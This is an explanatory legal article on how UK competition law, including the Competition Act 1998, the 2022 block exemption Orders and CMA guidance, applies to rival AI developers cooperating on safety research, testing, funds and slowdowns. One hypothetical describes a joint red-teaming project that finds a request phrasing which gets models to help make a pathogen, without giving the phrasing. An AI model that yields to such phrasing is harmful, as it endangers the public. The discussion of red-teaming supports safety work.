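# UK competition law and joint AI safety work: the 2023 Horizontal Guidance and the 2022 block exemption orders

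## The UK ban on anti-competitive agreements and its exemptions

UK competition law limits what rival businesses, including AI developers, may agree with one another. Suppose three companies that compete to sell access to large AI models want to cooperate on safety. They could pool staff and computing power in a joint research project on how to detect deception by a model. They could write a common safety standard listing the tests that every new model should pass before release. Or they could keep a shared incident database, where each company records cases in which its models caused harm or helped a criminal, so that the others can guard against the same failure.

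In each case, competitors would do together something they might otherwise do separately, and would learn something about each other. This raises a question of competition law but is far from enough to make the cooperation unlawful. The main statute is the Competition Act 1998. In December 2022 the government made two orders under it that exempt certain agreements: the Competition Act 1998 (Research and Development Agreements Block Exemption) Order 2022 (the Research Order) and the Competition Act 1998 (Specialisation Agreements Block Exemption) Order 2022 (the Specialisation Order). The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the law, explains its approach in its *Guidance on horizontal agreements* (2023) (the Horizontal Guidance). A horizontal agreement is one between actual or potential competitors. The Guidance has parts on research, information exchange and standards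 but none on AI safety, so anyone applying it to the three proposals has to reason from general rules.

US competition law, known as antitrust, is similarly uncertain. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) how the law should treat AI rivals that agree, for safety reasons, to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. It asked whether existing principles are enough to identify genuine safety cooperation or whether such agreements need special protection.

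### What the Chapter I prohibition covers

Section 2, in Part I of the Competition Act 1998, contains the basic ban, known as the Chapter I prohibition. It applies to agreements between undertakings, to concerted practices and to decisions by associations of undertakings, if their object or effect is the "prevention, restriction or distortion of competition within the United Kingdom" and they have the necessary connection with UK trade. The section lists typical cases. Price fixing and market sharing are there, as one would expect, but so is limiting or controlling "technical development or investment". AI developers therefore cannot assume that the ban concerns only prices. (A separate rule, the Chapter II prohibition, deals with abuse of a dominant position and can apply to the same facts.)

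An undertaking is any person or body engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal form or funding. The CMA gives companies, partnerships, sole traders and public entities as examples. A non-profit laboratory that sells access to its models is therefore an undertaking under the Act, even if its purposes are charitable. A company and its wholly owned subsidiary form a single undertaking, so a technology group cannot infringe Chapter I by making an agreement with an AI laboratory that it wholly owns.

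Chapter I can still apply when developers cooperate through a joint venture. If two developers set up a jointly controlled safety institute and both exercise decisive influence over it, the CMA will generally not apply Chapter I to agreements between the developers and the institute about the markets where the institute is active. It may still apply the prohibition to the agreement that creates the institute, and to any agreement the developers make with each other without the institute.

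Competitors include companies that have not yet entered the market. Two undertakings are actual competitors if they are active on the same product and geographic market. An outsider is a potential competitor if it has "real, concrete possibilities" of entering within a short time. Wanting to enter is not enough, but there is no need to prove that the outsider would certainly have entered or would have survived. Relevant evidence includes preparatory steps and an established company's view that the outsider is likely to enter. A start-up that has trained a model and is preparing to sell it could well be a competitor already.

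The Act also requires some form of coordination, but the threshold is low. An agreement exists once two or more undertakings have expressed a common will to cooperate. In a concerted practice, undertakings have reached no agreement but knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, and conduct on the market follows as a result. If employees of two developers told each other at a safety workshop when their next models would come out, and one company then moved its launch date because of what it heard, that could be a concerted practice even if they signed nothing. An association of undertakings can also infringe. This is a body through which businesses of the same general type represent and defend their interests, such as a trade association. An industry forum of AI developers would probably qualify if it did this for its members.

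A developer that adopts a safety policy on its own is outside Chapter I because it has not coordinated with anyone. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), a post about pricing algorithms, confirms that the prohibition covers conduct only to the extent that it amounts to an agreement or concerted practice between undertakings. It adds that competitors can break the law by exchanging information indirectly, through a third party such as a supplier of algorithms. By the same logic, having an independent company run the incident database would not by itself take the database outside the prohibition.

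### Restrictions by object and by effect

Coordination between competitors does not in itself restrict competition. Under the Act, an agreement can restrict competition in two ways, which differ in how much an enforcer has to prove.

An agreement between a small town's estate agents on the minimum commission they will charge sellers is a restriction by object, which means it is harmful enough by its nature that the CMA need not show that any seller paid more. The Horizontal Guidance cites a CMA decision of December 2019 on residential estate agency services as an example of price fixing. Its other examples of object restrictions include bid rigging, agreements to limit output, exchanges of competitively sensitive information (information that reduces competitive uncertainty in the market and can influence other businesses' strategy) and payments to a competitor to delay the launch of a competing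 product.

Courts interpret the category strictly. They look at the agreement's terms, its aims, and its legal and economic context, including the nature of the products and how the market actually works. The parties may point to benefits for competition if these are demonstrated, significant and specific to the agreement. Such evidence can show that an agreement of a normally suspect type cannot do harm in its particular setting.

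The CMA may consider what the parties intended, but it does not have to prove a bad intention. An agreement can restrict competition by object even if it also pursues another aim. The Guidance bases this point partly on a 2008 judgment of the EU Court of Justice about a scheme to reduce excess capacity among Irish beef processors, and also uses that judgment as its example of an agreement to limit output. AI developers who agreed to limit what they sell could not keep their agreement out of the object category by showing that they were sincerely concerned about safety.

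Now suppose that two of the town's three bakeries close their own kitchens and open a shared one. A shared kitchen is not harmful in itself, and it may make bread cheaper. But the two bakeries now have most of their costs in common, their managers talk every day, and each may stop trying to undercut the other. If that happens, the agreement is a restriction by effect. To establish one, the CMA must compare competition under the agreement with the competition there would have been without it (the counterfactual). It must then show an appreciable adverse impact, actual or likely, on at least one of the things businesses compete over, such as price, output, quality, variety or innovation. A good deal depends on the parties' market power, which is the ability to keep prices profitably above the competitive level for a period of time, or to keep output, quality or innovation below it.

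The comparison can decide a case. In *Agents' Mutual v Gascoigne Halman* (2017), which the Guidance cites, a group of estate agents had created a new online property portal and restricted its members' use of other portals. The Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court, found that this rule had no restrictive effect, because without it the portal could not have entered the market and there would have been one fewer competitor.

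Chapter I applies only to appreciable restrictions of competition. The CMA takes into account a European Commission notice on agreements of minor importance when judging whether a restriction is appreciable. Under the notice, an agreement between competitors does not appreciably restrict competition if their combined share is 10% or less of every market the agreement affects. The limit falls to 5% where parallel networks of agreements cumulatively restrict competition on the market. Two developers with 4% and 5% of a market would be under the 10% limit, but adding a third with 6% would bring the total to 15%, which is over it. An agreement over the limit is not presumed illegal, but the parties have to examine its likely effects properly. The limits do not protect a restriction by object, however small the companies are.

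The requirement of an effect on UK trade seldom limits the ban much. The CMA considers it very unlikely that an agreement could appreciably restrict competition within the UK without affecting trade there. The requirement matters mainly for agreements that companies make and carry out abroad.

### Section 9 and the block exemptions

An agreement that restricts competition may still be lawful. Section 9, also in Part I of the Act, exempts it if it meets all four of these conditions:

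- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the resulting benefit.
- Every restriction that it places on the parties is indispensable to achieving that benefit.
- It does not give the parties the chance to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

Restrictions by object and restrictions by effect can both qualify for exemption in principle. The Act places the burden of proof on whoever claims the exemption. The Supreme Court held in *Sainsbury's v Visa* (2020) that the ordinary civil standard, the balance of probabilities, applies. The CMA cites the same judgment as requiring "cogent empirical evidence" of the claimed benefits. Developers who relied on safety gains would have to prove them to that standard and with that kind of evidence. The exemption lasts only as long as the facts support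 it, so an agreement that qualifies when a market has six strong competitors may stop qualifying if four of them leave.

The parties to an agreement do not have to apply to the CMA for permission, but they must assess the agreement themselves and bear the risk of being wrong. In *Collaborating with other businesses* (2025), a short guide for non-lawyers, the CMA states that it cannot give legal advice. It invites businesses to write in if uncertainty about the law is putting them off a collaboration that might benefit consumers or the wider economy, but warns that it is unlikely to act in every case. The CMA also accepts requests for informal guidance on planned environmental sustainability agreements.

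Self-assessment under section 9 is difficult because the conditions are open-ended and evidence about future benefits is hard to find. A block exemption removes much of that burden for common types of agreement. The CMA identifies a category of agreements that are likely to satisfy section 9, consults the public and makes a recommendation, and the Secretary of State then makes an order. An agreement that falls within the category and meets every condition in the order is automatically exempt. The parties need not argue the four section 9 conditions, but they must be able to prove that the order covers their agreement. Companies can check the order's conditions, such as limits on market share and lists of forbidden terms, in advance. Some terms, called hardcore restrictions, are so serious that including one removes the exemption from the whole agreement.

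The Research Order and the Specialisation Order came into force on 1 January 2023, replacing two EU regulations that had continued to apply after Brexit. The Research Order covers joint research and research that one party pays another to do, subject to conditions, for example on access to the results. The Specialisation Order covers joint production, and agreements under which one business stops making a product and buys it from another. Ministers have since made the Competition Act 1998 (Technology Transfer Agreements Block Exemption) Order 2026, which covers technology licences. The 2026 order also amended the Research Order slightly from 1 May 2026, adding Scottish procurement law to a definition and removing two paragraphs from an article on retained EU regulations.

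Under the Specialisation Order, the CMA may demand information about an agreement, normally within ten working days, and may cancel the automatic exemption for a party that fails to answer without reasonable excuse. It may also cancel the exemption for a particular agreement that it believes does not satisfy section 9. In either case, it must first give written notice and consider the parties' responses. The Order expires at the end of 2035.

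An agreement that does not meet an Order's conditions is not unlawful for that reason alone. The parties can amend it to meet the conditions or rely on section 9. Ministers can also exclude agreements from Chapter I on public policy grounds, and the notes to Part I record that a 2020 groceries order did so. However, the CMA warns that businesses remain subject to the prohibition even when a public authority has urged them to cooperate.

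### What happens after a breach

A prohibited agreement is void, so no party can enforce it in court. If only some of its terms are unlawful and a court can separate them from the others, the others may still be enforceable. Depending on which terms are void, a developer that helped fund a joint research project could have no contractual claim to the results.

The CMA can also impose a financial penalty of up to 10% of the undertaking's turnover. Part I requires it to set the amount with regard to the seriousness of the infringement and the need to deter both the company concerned and others. The cap applies to worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's briefing *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026). If AI is a small part of a large technology group's sales, the maximum penalty could exceed everything that its AI business earns. The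 Act gives "small agreements" limited immunity from penalties, but this immunity does not cover price fixing or prevent other enforcement action.

Third parties who suffer loss can sue for damages, including as a class. LexisNexis' *UK competition update* (2026) reports that the Competition Appeal Tribunal approved a collective settlement in a case about car carriers. Individuals who take part in a cartel can also face criminal liability under section 188 of the Enterprise Act 2002, according to a legal guide on Mondaq.

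### Agreements between foreign developers

Many leading AI developers have their headquarters outside the UK. Until the end of 2024, Chapter I applied to an agreement only if the parties implemented it in the UK or intended to. From 1 January 2025, section 119 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 extended Chapter I to agreements implemented elsewhere, if their likely effect on UK trade is "immediate, substantial and foreseeable". Agreements that the parties implement in the UK, or intend to implement there, still fall under the prohibition if they may affect UK trade. The old rule still applies to agreements made before 2025.

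Two Californian developers who agree on the terms they will offer British customers are implementing their agreement in the UK, wherever they signed it. The wider rule matters if the same two companies agree to merge their competing research programmes and do all the work in California. If British businesses would have bought the products of both programmes, the effect on UK trade may be substantial and foreseeable. The effect may not be immediate, though, since neither product exists yet.

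The Horizontal Guidance still describes the old rule, that Chapter I "only applies to agreements implemented, or intended to be implemented, in the UK", with a footnote on the government's plan to change the law. As of January 2026 the web page for the CMA's *Horizontal agreements* (2023) listed no update since publication on 16 August 2023. On this point the statute prevails. The Act and the Orders are law, and the higher courts' judgments on what they mean are binding. The Guidance ranks below both. It sets out how the CMA applies the Chapter I prohibition, and the CMA accepts that it does not displace case law. That case law includes many judgments that the EU Court of Justice gave before the end of 2020, so many of the Guidance's footnotes cite EU cases. A company that follows the Guidance has good reason to expect the CMA to agree with it, but a customer suing for damages can ask a court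 to read the Act differently.

An exemption under section 9 or the Orders does not affect the equivalent prohibitions of other jurisdictions, such as Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Developers who sell in the UK, the EU and the US therefore need to check whether their agreements are lawful under each system.

### The order of the questions

The first question under UK law is whether the agreement appreciably restricts competition, by object or by effect. If it does not, Chapter I does not apply and the parties need no exemption. If it does, they ask whether one of the Orders covers it and, if neither does, whether they can prove all four section 9 conditions. The partners in a joint research project may prefer to start with the Research Order, because an agreement that meets its conditions is lawful under Chapter I whether or not it restricts competition.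 Neither Order covers standard-setting or the exchange of information as such, so the developers have to show that the safety standard and the incident database either do not restrict competition or meet the section 9 conditions.

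## Whether joint safety work restricts competition at all

Developers who plan joint safety work can avoid a good deal of analysis by first checking whether it restricts competition at all. The argument that safety work never does so needs two premises, each true of some projects and false of others: that developers do not compete on safety, and that what they learn from safety research does not affect the price, output or quality of their products or the pace of innovation. The answer also depends heavily on who the partners are, since cooperation cannot reduce competition between partners who would never have competed.

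### Which partners compete with each other

Potential competitors count as well as actual ones, so for joint research the CMA looks at whether the partners could have competed without the research agreement. A start-up can be a potential competitor before it has a finished product or even a licence it needs. The agreement itself may also be evidence of potential competition. If a large developer pays a start-up not to launch a tool that detects misuse of AI models, it presumably regards the start-up as a possible rival.

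Some partners plainly do not compete with each other. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, Yale Journal of Law & Technology, 2021) examined fourteen proposed forms of AI cooperation under the EU's equivalent of Chapter I. One proposal was for AI developers and chip companies to work together on secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer where a program runs in isolation. Hua and Belfield expected competition law to treat such work favourably because AI software and hardware complement each other. The case for favourable treatment would be less clear if the developer also sold its own chips.

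Companies compete in innovation if they pursue, or are able and likely to pursue, rival research towards the same new product, technology or aim. Two developers can therefore be competitors in a field where neither has anything to sell yet.

### Universities, evaluators and the AI Security Institute

Many safety projects include a partner that is not a commercial developer. If that partner is not an undertaking, Chapter I does not apply to the developer's agreement with it. Hua and Belfield suggest that a pure research institute that supplies no goods or services on the market may not be an undertaking, though they note that a non-profit can be one. On that reasoning, a university group that studies how models behave and publishes its findings has a good case for being outside Chapter I. The same university probably acts as an undertaking when it licenses patents or sells testing services,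 as does a non-profit evaluator that charges developers for testing their models.

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models. Even a public body can be an undertaking if its activity is economic. Testing models to inform ministers, without selling anything, is probably not an economic activity. If the institute began to sell safety certificates in competition with private evaluators, it might well be an undertaking for that activity. Both conclusions are inferences from the general definition of an undertaking, and neither is settled.

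Even if such a partner is an undertaking, it is often not a competitor. In one of the CMA's examples, a major pesticide producer pays a university to improve an ingredient so that farmers need less pesticide for the same yields. The university is good at such research but sells neither pesticides nor ingredients, and the CMA treats them as non-competitors. A developer that paid a university to look for weaknesses in its safeguards would be in a similar position.

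However, a university's involvement does not change the relationship between the other partners. If two rival developers join the same university project and agree to close their own projects on the subject, they have made an agreement between competitors, even if the university runs the laboratory.

### Whether developers compete on safety

Companies compete on quality as well as price, and at least part of safety is an aspect of quality. A model that leaks confidential documents, or follows instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page, is a worse product for a business customer.

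Developers also advertise safety. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes Anthropic's statement that it builds "systems that people can rely on" and Microsoft's commitment to AI that is "transparent, reliable, and worthy of trust". In 2021, Hua and Belfield called responsible development "an essential competitive parameter", citing the commercial harm that can follow when a company falls short, as in the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data.

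Company slogans are weak evidence of why customers buy. Felstead doubts that the market rewards safety enough, and worries that rivals will neglect it to release their products first. But that worry also counts against the first premise. If a developer can get ahead by spending less on safety, its safety spending is a competitive choice, and an agreement with rivals about that spending can affect competition. The premise is more convincing for research on risks that customers do not weigh when they choose a model, such as a future system escaping human control.

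### Whether safety findings affect products

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a good test of the second premise. People compare a model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. Safety researchers helped to develop the method to get AI systems to do what people want, and it also made language models much more useful. OpenAI used it to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In tests the company published in 2022, people preferred that model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so this safety research affected both quality and cost.

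If two leading developers had invented the method together and kept it to themselves, neither could have used it to get ahead of the other, and the rest of the industry might have fallen behind both. Other findings have less to do with the product. For example, counting how often ten models help with a dangerous chemistry question does not make any of them cheaper, although a bad result might lead a developer to postpone a release.

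The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, because an agreement about safety may restrict competition in something else. Hua and Belfield consider a developer that agrees with a rival to move its researchers from advanced AI to safety work. The safety research is harmless, but the two companies now compete less in developing advanced AI. Hua and Belfield think the agreement could breach the EU prohibition, though it might still qualify for exemption.

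Although developers compete on safety, joint work on it does not necessarily restrict competition. Rivals often work together on something they compete over and go on competing.

### Research that generally does not restrict competition

According to the CMA, cooperation on basic research generally does not restrict competition. Basic research here means experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn about the foundations of phenomena and observable facts. The CMA takes the same view of research agreements between non-competitors without market power.

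Under the Guidance, joint research is also unlikely to restrict competition where the partners could not, for objective reasons, have done it independently. They may lack money, skilled staff or technology. The agreement then removes no competition, because the partners would not have run competing projects without it. Shared computing power, which Felstead lists among the ways to cooperate on safety, could qualify. Two small developers who rent computers together for tests that neither could afford alone are unlikely to restrict competition, unless a less restrictive arrangement would have worked. The largest developers will find this harder to argue because they can usually pay for their own tests.

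If the partners do not jointly license, produce or market the results of their work, the agreement generally has no restrictive effects unless it appreciably reduces competition in innovation.

A general plan to cooperate may not restrict competition either. In another CMA example, three leading renewable energy companies sign a memorandum that sets a common research agenda and rules for later projects. The CMA concludes that the memorandum does not restrict competition, because without specific projects it is impossible to say whether the companies are competitors in them. It would have to assess each later project separately. OpenAI said that it had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). If their arrangement is only a shared agenda, it resembles the memorandum, but any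 projects under it need their own analysis.

With other research agreements, the CMA's main concerns are that the partners will compete less with each other, collude more easily or shut out third parties. Shutting out third parties is a risk where a partner has market power and the agreement contains exclusivity or non-compete terms. If the research aims to improve an existing product, harm is likely only if the partners together have a strong position, entry is difficult and other competitors cannot constrain them. For research into something entirely new, the CMA considers how many others have competing projects and how close the partners are to launch. Merging two projects that are nearly ready is more likely to harm competition than merging two early ideas with uncertain results.

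A research agreement can also restrict competition by object if the research is mainly a cover for something else. The partners might use it to delay a product, to stop improving one they developed together, or to coordinate the features of products outside the project. Two developers would be coordinating features in this way if they used meetings about joint safety tests to agree what their next models would be able to do.

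### Ancillary and minor restrictions

Even a harmless project usually limits the partners' freedom a little. A term that does so is an ancillary restraint, and falls outside Chapter I, if the cooperation has neutral or positive effects on competition and the term is objectively necessary for it and proportionate to its aims. A term is necessary only if the cooperation would be impossible without it, not merely harder or less profitable.

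Suppose three developers let one another's safety staff test their unreleased models. A term that forbids the testers to use this access for anything else is probably ancillary, because no developer would hand over its model without it. A promise that nobody will release a new model until the tests are over is probably not ancillary, because the tests could go ahead without it. The CMA applies the same standard to information that the partners exchange to do the research.

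A restriction that is necessary at first may not stay necessary. In *Bookmakers' Afternoon Greyhound Services v Amalgamated Racing* (2009), racecourse owners had sold media rights collectively to help a new company enter a market with only one existing business. The Court of Appeal accepted that the joint selling was necessary to get the new company started, but said the position might well be different once the licences expired.

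Restrictions by effect that are not appreciable also fall outside the prohibition, but partners can rely on the 10% limit only if their combined share is within it on every market the agreement affects. For example, two developers who together have 6% of chatbot sales and 14% of coding assistant sales cannot rely on the limit if they cooperate on making AI-written code more secure, because that work affects the market for coding assistants. An agreement that contains a hardcore restriction loses this protection at any market share. Hua and Belfield observe that the companies whose cooperation matters most for AI safety are also likely to have significant market shares.

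### Three projects

Suppose two leading developers study together how language models represent facts, and publish all their methods, code and results. This is interpretability research, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. If the main purpose is to understand how models function, it fits the CMA's definition of basic research well, even if both companies later find uses for what they learn. The definition does not require publication, but publishing lets other developers use the results, so the partners have little chance of shutting them out. The project probably does not restrict competition, even if the two are the largest companies in the industry. That could change if they also agreed to close their own interpretability projects, or if the joint work turned into developing a method for running models more cheaply.

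A joint safety classifier, a smaller model that screens requests to a main model and blocks dangerous ones, is a harder case. Suppose two developers jointly develop one as a product, which each then sells separately at its own price. If one has the necessary data on biology and the other on cybersecurity, and neither could soon obtain what it lacks, the project has not deprived customers of a second classifier. If each could have built its own, the project has replaced two efforts with one, and whether this restricts competition depends on the rest of the market.

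In a similar example from the CMA, two manufacturers of a vehicle component, with shares of 15% and 20%, combine their research on improving it but continue to make and sell it separately. They have three other significant competitors, and one of the major manufacturers has introduced a new version in each of the last three years. Although the combined share of 35% is well over the 10% limit, the CMA thinks an appreciable restriction is unlikely. It should be at least as unlikely for two developers with 12% and 9% of classifier sales and four active rivals. Their case would be much weaker if nobody else could develop a comparable classifier. If they agreed on a common price or promised not to improve the classifier separately, they would probably restrict competition by object.

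The greatest risk arises if rivals replace their separate safety teams with a joint one. In the CMA's closest example, two companies each have a prototype of a new electronic component, about 18 months from the market. They agree to finish only one, and expect to do so in less than a year. Nobody else is developing an alternative or could develop one. The CMA considers the agreement likely to restrict competition and to be unlawful, because a somewhat earlier launch is unlikely to make up for the loss of the second product.

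Three developers who closed their safety teams and funded a single institute would be in a slightly different position. Much safety research is far from any product launch, and universities and other companies would continue theirs. But if the three teams had been trying different methods, customers could lose the benefit of two of them, and the developers could no longer win business from each other through better research on safeguards. This could restrict competition even if the contract does not forbid separate research, since a partner may abandon its own project anyway. A developer that was about to close its team for lack of money would give up little. The risk would be much lower if all three kept their teams and used the institute for additional work.

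The CMA normally takes account of changes in the facts when it assesses an agreement. But if the partners have abandoned projects that nobody can revive, it looks only at the facts at the time they carried out the agreement. Safety teams may be easier to rebuild than a half-finished product, so the three developers could not count on a favourable assessment lasting. If the institute amounted to a merger under the Enterprise Act 2002, merger control would apply to its creation instead of Chapter I.

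### Whether competition law obstructs safety work

Writers on AI governance have worried for years that competition law might discourage joint safety work. Drawing mainly on US law, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) accepts that joint work by rival laboratories can raise antitrust issues, but argues that it can benefit consumers with the right governance procedures. It also cites a US Supreme Court case in which engineers claimed that price competition would make their work unsafe. The court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the policy behind the antitrust laws.

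Hua and Belfield concluded that EU competition law should not be an "insurmountable obstacle" to genuine safety cooperation. In their view, fairly easy changes, such as having an independent body monitor developers instead of letting them monitor each other, would greatly reduce the risk. Felstead argues that in the US, fear of an antitrust case may deter developers even if the fear is unfounded. In 2024 Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. The request shows real uncertainty, but Anthropic has an interest in the answer, and the request does not show how much cooperation has been deterred. Some cooperation has gone ahead. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and neither had to give up its own research to do so.

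In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts whose answers the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

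By the autumn of 2026, the US dispute was largely about slowing AI down. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had already agreed to slow down. Stan (2026) writes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements.

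A slowdown is a much harder case than joint research. Felstead analyses a proposal under which developers would stop work whenever a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities. The antitrust risk is small if each developer decides for itself to pause, but considerable if they sign a contract to pause together. Having a common auditor tell them all when to stop might help their case, but could still look like a joint limit on output. The answers would probably be similar in the UK, where the Competition Act names limits on technical development as a typical restriction. If UK legislation required the pause, the Chapter I prohibition would not apply, because it does not cover what companies do to comply with a legal requirement.

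## Which joint safety research the Research Order covers

If a joint safety project might restrict competition, the Research Order can exempt it automatically. The developers' agreement has to fit the Order's definition of a research and development agreement, provide for sharing the results as the Order requires and leave out certain terms. Rivals must also satisfy article 8, which sets a market-share limit and a test that counts competing research efforts. The government made the Order so that competition law would not deter businesses from agreements that the CMA considers beneficial overall, according to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2022).

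Most joint safety research easily fits the Research Order's definition. The conditions on sharing are harder to meet, because safety researchers sometimes produce findings that are dangerous to share. The ban on limiting output is also harder to comply with for developers who want to combine research with a slowdown.

### What counts as joint research

The Order defines research and development broadly. The definition covers theoretical analysis, systematic study, experiments, technical testing, and activities aimed at acquiring know-how about products, technologies or processes. It also covers setting up facilities for any of this work and obtaining intellectual property rights for the results. Products include services, such as models that customers use over the internet. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy says the definition covers earlier stages of research than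 the EU regulation the Order replaced.

The Research Order covers agreements on the conditions under which the parties pursue joint research, paid-for research, or joint exploitation of the results of either. Research is joint if the parties do it through a common team or organisation, jointly entrust it to a third party, or divide the work among themselves, with each taking part. In paid-for research, at least one party does the work and at least one "financing party" pays for it without doing any of it.

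In red-teaming, testers attack a model to find out how someone could get it to misbehave. This is technical testing of a product, so a joint red-teaming project is research under the Order. The developers could form one team, hire an outside evaluator together or divide the tests among themselves. Testing each other's models under a shared plan would probably count as dividing the tests. But if two developers test their own models without a common plan and later swap the results, they have probably not done joint research, and the Order does not cover exchanges of information as such.

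The Order also covers a shared interpretability programme, because it is systematic study and experimentation. The partners need not know at the outset what product might result, since the Order also provides for research towards a broader aim, which it calls an R&D cluster. Such basic research seldom needs an exemption, but an exemption becomes more useful if the partners move towards a product, such as a tool that monitors a model's internal workings for signs of deception.

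An agreement that relates to no specific project, such as the general memorandum in the CMA's renewable energy example, is not a research agreement under the Order. The Order also excludes agreements whose main object is to license or transfer intellectual property. But licensing terms inside a research agreement can be exempt if they are directly related to and necessary for the research or joint exploitation.

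### Funds that pay outside researchers

Research that rivals finance through a shared fund for outside researchers can be joint or paid-for. If two developers commission a university that is not a party to their agreement, the research is joint because they have entrusted it to a third party. If the university is a party and the developers only pay, the research is paid-for. The difference affects how the parties calculate their market shares under article 8. It also affects who must have access to the results, since the Order guarantees access only to parties.

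Leading developers already fund safety research together. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, these four companies and several philanthropic partners have supported a fund of more than $10 million, established in October 2023. The Meridian Institute ran it at first, and the Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close. In December 2025 the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, including universities, non-profits and companies. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

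The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is larger and funds research on how to make AI systems act as people intend. The institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. The funders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, as well as public bodies and philanthropies. Applications have closed, and the institute thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

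OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that this money does not influence how the project selects research, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria. The funders' role in selection matters for competition law because rivals who choose research topics together have more opportunity to steer research away from work that threatens them than rivals who only contribute money.

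The agreement that sets up a fund may not be a research agreement under the Order. If it does not commit the funders to a specific project, it resembles the CMA's memorandum. The individual grants could still be agreements for paid-for research. Developers who give money to independent researchers and keep their own safety programmes probably do not restrict competition, so they may not need an exemption.

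Those who do need one have to check the terms of each grant. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* says that projects funded by the UK government use a non-negotiable standard agreement, but that other funders may set different terms. Funders count as financing parties only if they stay out of the research. A developer that lent its own scientists to a project would be doing part of the work, so the project would probably be joint research.

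### Access to the final results

Under article 5, the agreement must give every party access to the final results, for both further research and exploitation, as soon as reasonably practicable after they become available. Access includes any resulting intellectual property rights and know-how, and means at least a right to use them. Publishing a paper may therefore not be enough. If a university patents the method in the paper and promises no licence to the developers who paid for the work, those developers have no right to use it.

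The article allows three kinds of limit. The parties may charge each other for access, as long as the price is not so high that it effectively prevents access. They may agree that certain research bodies will use the results only for further research. If they have divided exploitation between them, for example by type of customer, they may limit access for exploitation to match that division. Apart from a reasonable charge, they may not limit access for further research.

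This can be a problem when the results are dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes the AI Safety Fund's support for tests of whether advanced models could help malicious people do dangerous virology work. Suppose two large developers and a start-up run a joint red-teaming project on this risk. They discover a way of phrasing requests that gets all their models to give detailed help with making a pathogen, and they want to limit the finding to people who need it.

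Article 5 requires the parties to give one another access to the finding, but not to tell the public. Each company can probably decide which of its employees see the details. The Order has no exception for dangerous information, so the two large developers would not meet the condition if they withheld the finding from the start-up because they distrusted its security. They also would not meet it by leaving the details only with the AI Security Institute, because the parties would then have no right to use those details.

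A term that allows the parties to use the finding only to build defences would also be risky. The Order allows parties to limit one another's exploitation to particular fields of use, so the term might be acceptable for products. It would not be acceptable for research, because a developer that studies the attack to find stronger versions of it is also doing further research.

Other precautions are easier to defend, although the Order does not settle whether they are allowed. Article 5 covers only final results, so the joint team could probably withhold its working records, such as full transcripts of the tests, but it could not avoid the condition by calling the finding provisional. The parties could require one another to store the finding securely and record who opens it. They would argue that these rules control how a party handles the information without reducing its right to use it.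 A delay of a few weeks to repair the affected models might be compatible with "as soon as reasonably practicable", but a year's delay while two of the three parties prepared a product would not be.

The safest course is for the large developers to choose the parties according to how dangerous the research is. They could make good security a condition of joining, or run the most dangerous tests as a separate project with fewer parties, all of whom have full access. If they still need to withhold results from one party, they lose the exemption and have to assess the agreement individually. The CMA accepts that exclusive rights to exploit results may satisfy section 9 if they are economically indispensable given the market, the risks and the size of the investment. That reasoning is about making an investment worthwhile, so developers who withheld a finding for security would have to prove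 a different kind of need.

### The exception for research bodies

The exception for research bodies lets research institutes, academic bodies and undertakings that supply research as a commercial service and do not normally exploit the results agree to use the results only for further research. This is useful for safety funds because many of the people they pay have no product to sell. In the CMA's pesticide example, the Order can still cover the agreement even though the producer keeps all commercial use and the university may only continue its research.

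The California Institute of Technology and the University of Toronto, which both received AI Safety Fund grants, are academic bodies. Nemesys Insights LLC, a company that also received a grant, would qualify only if it supplies research as a service and does not normally sell products or license technology based on the results. A start-up that plans to sell the monitoring tool it develops with a grant would probably not qualify, so the funders could not rely on this exception to reserve commercial use for themselves.

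The exception does not allow a developer to stop a university from following up an unwelcome result. It is less clear whether the developer could stop the university from publishing. The Order guarantees a right to use the results and does not mention publication, but a complete ban might make further research so unattractive to academics that the right would be of little use.

### Existing know-how, training methods and model weights

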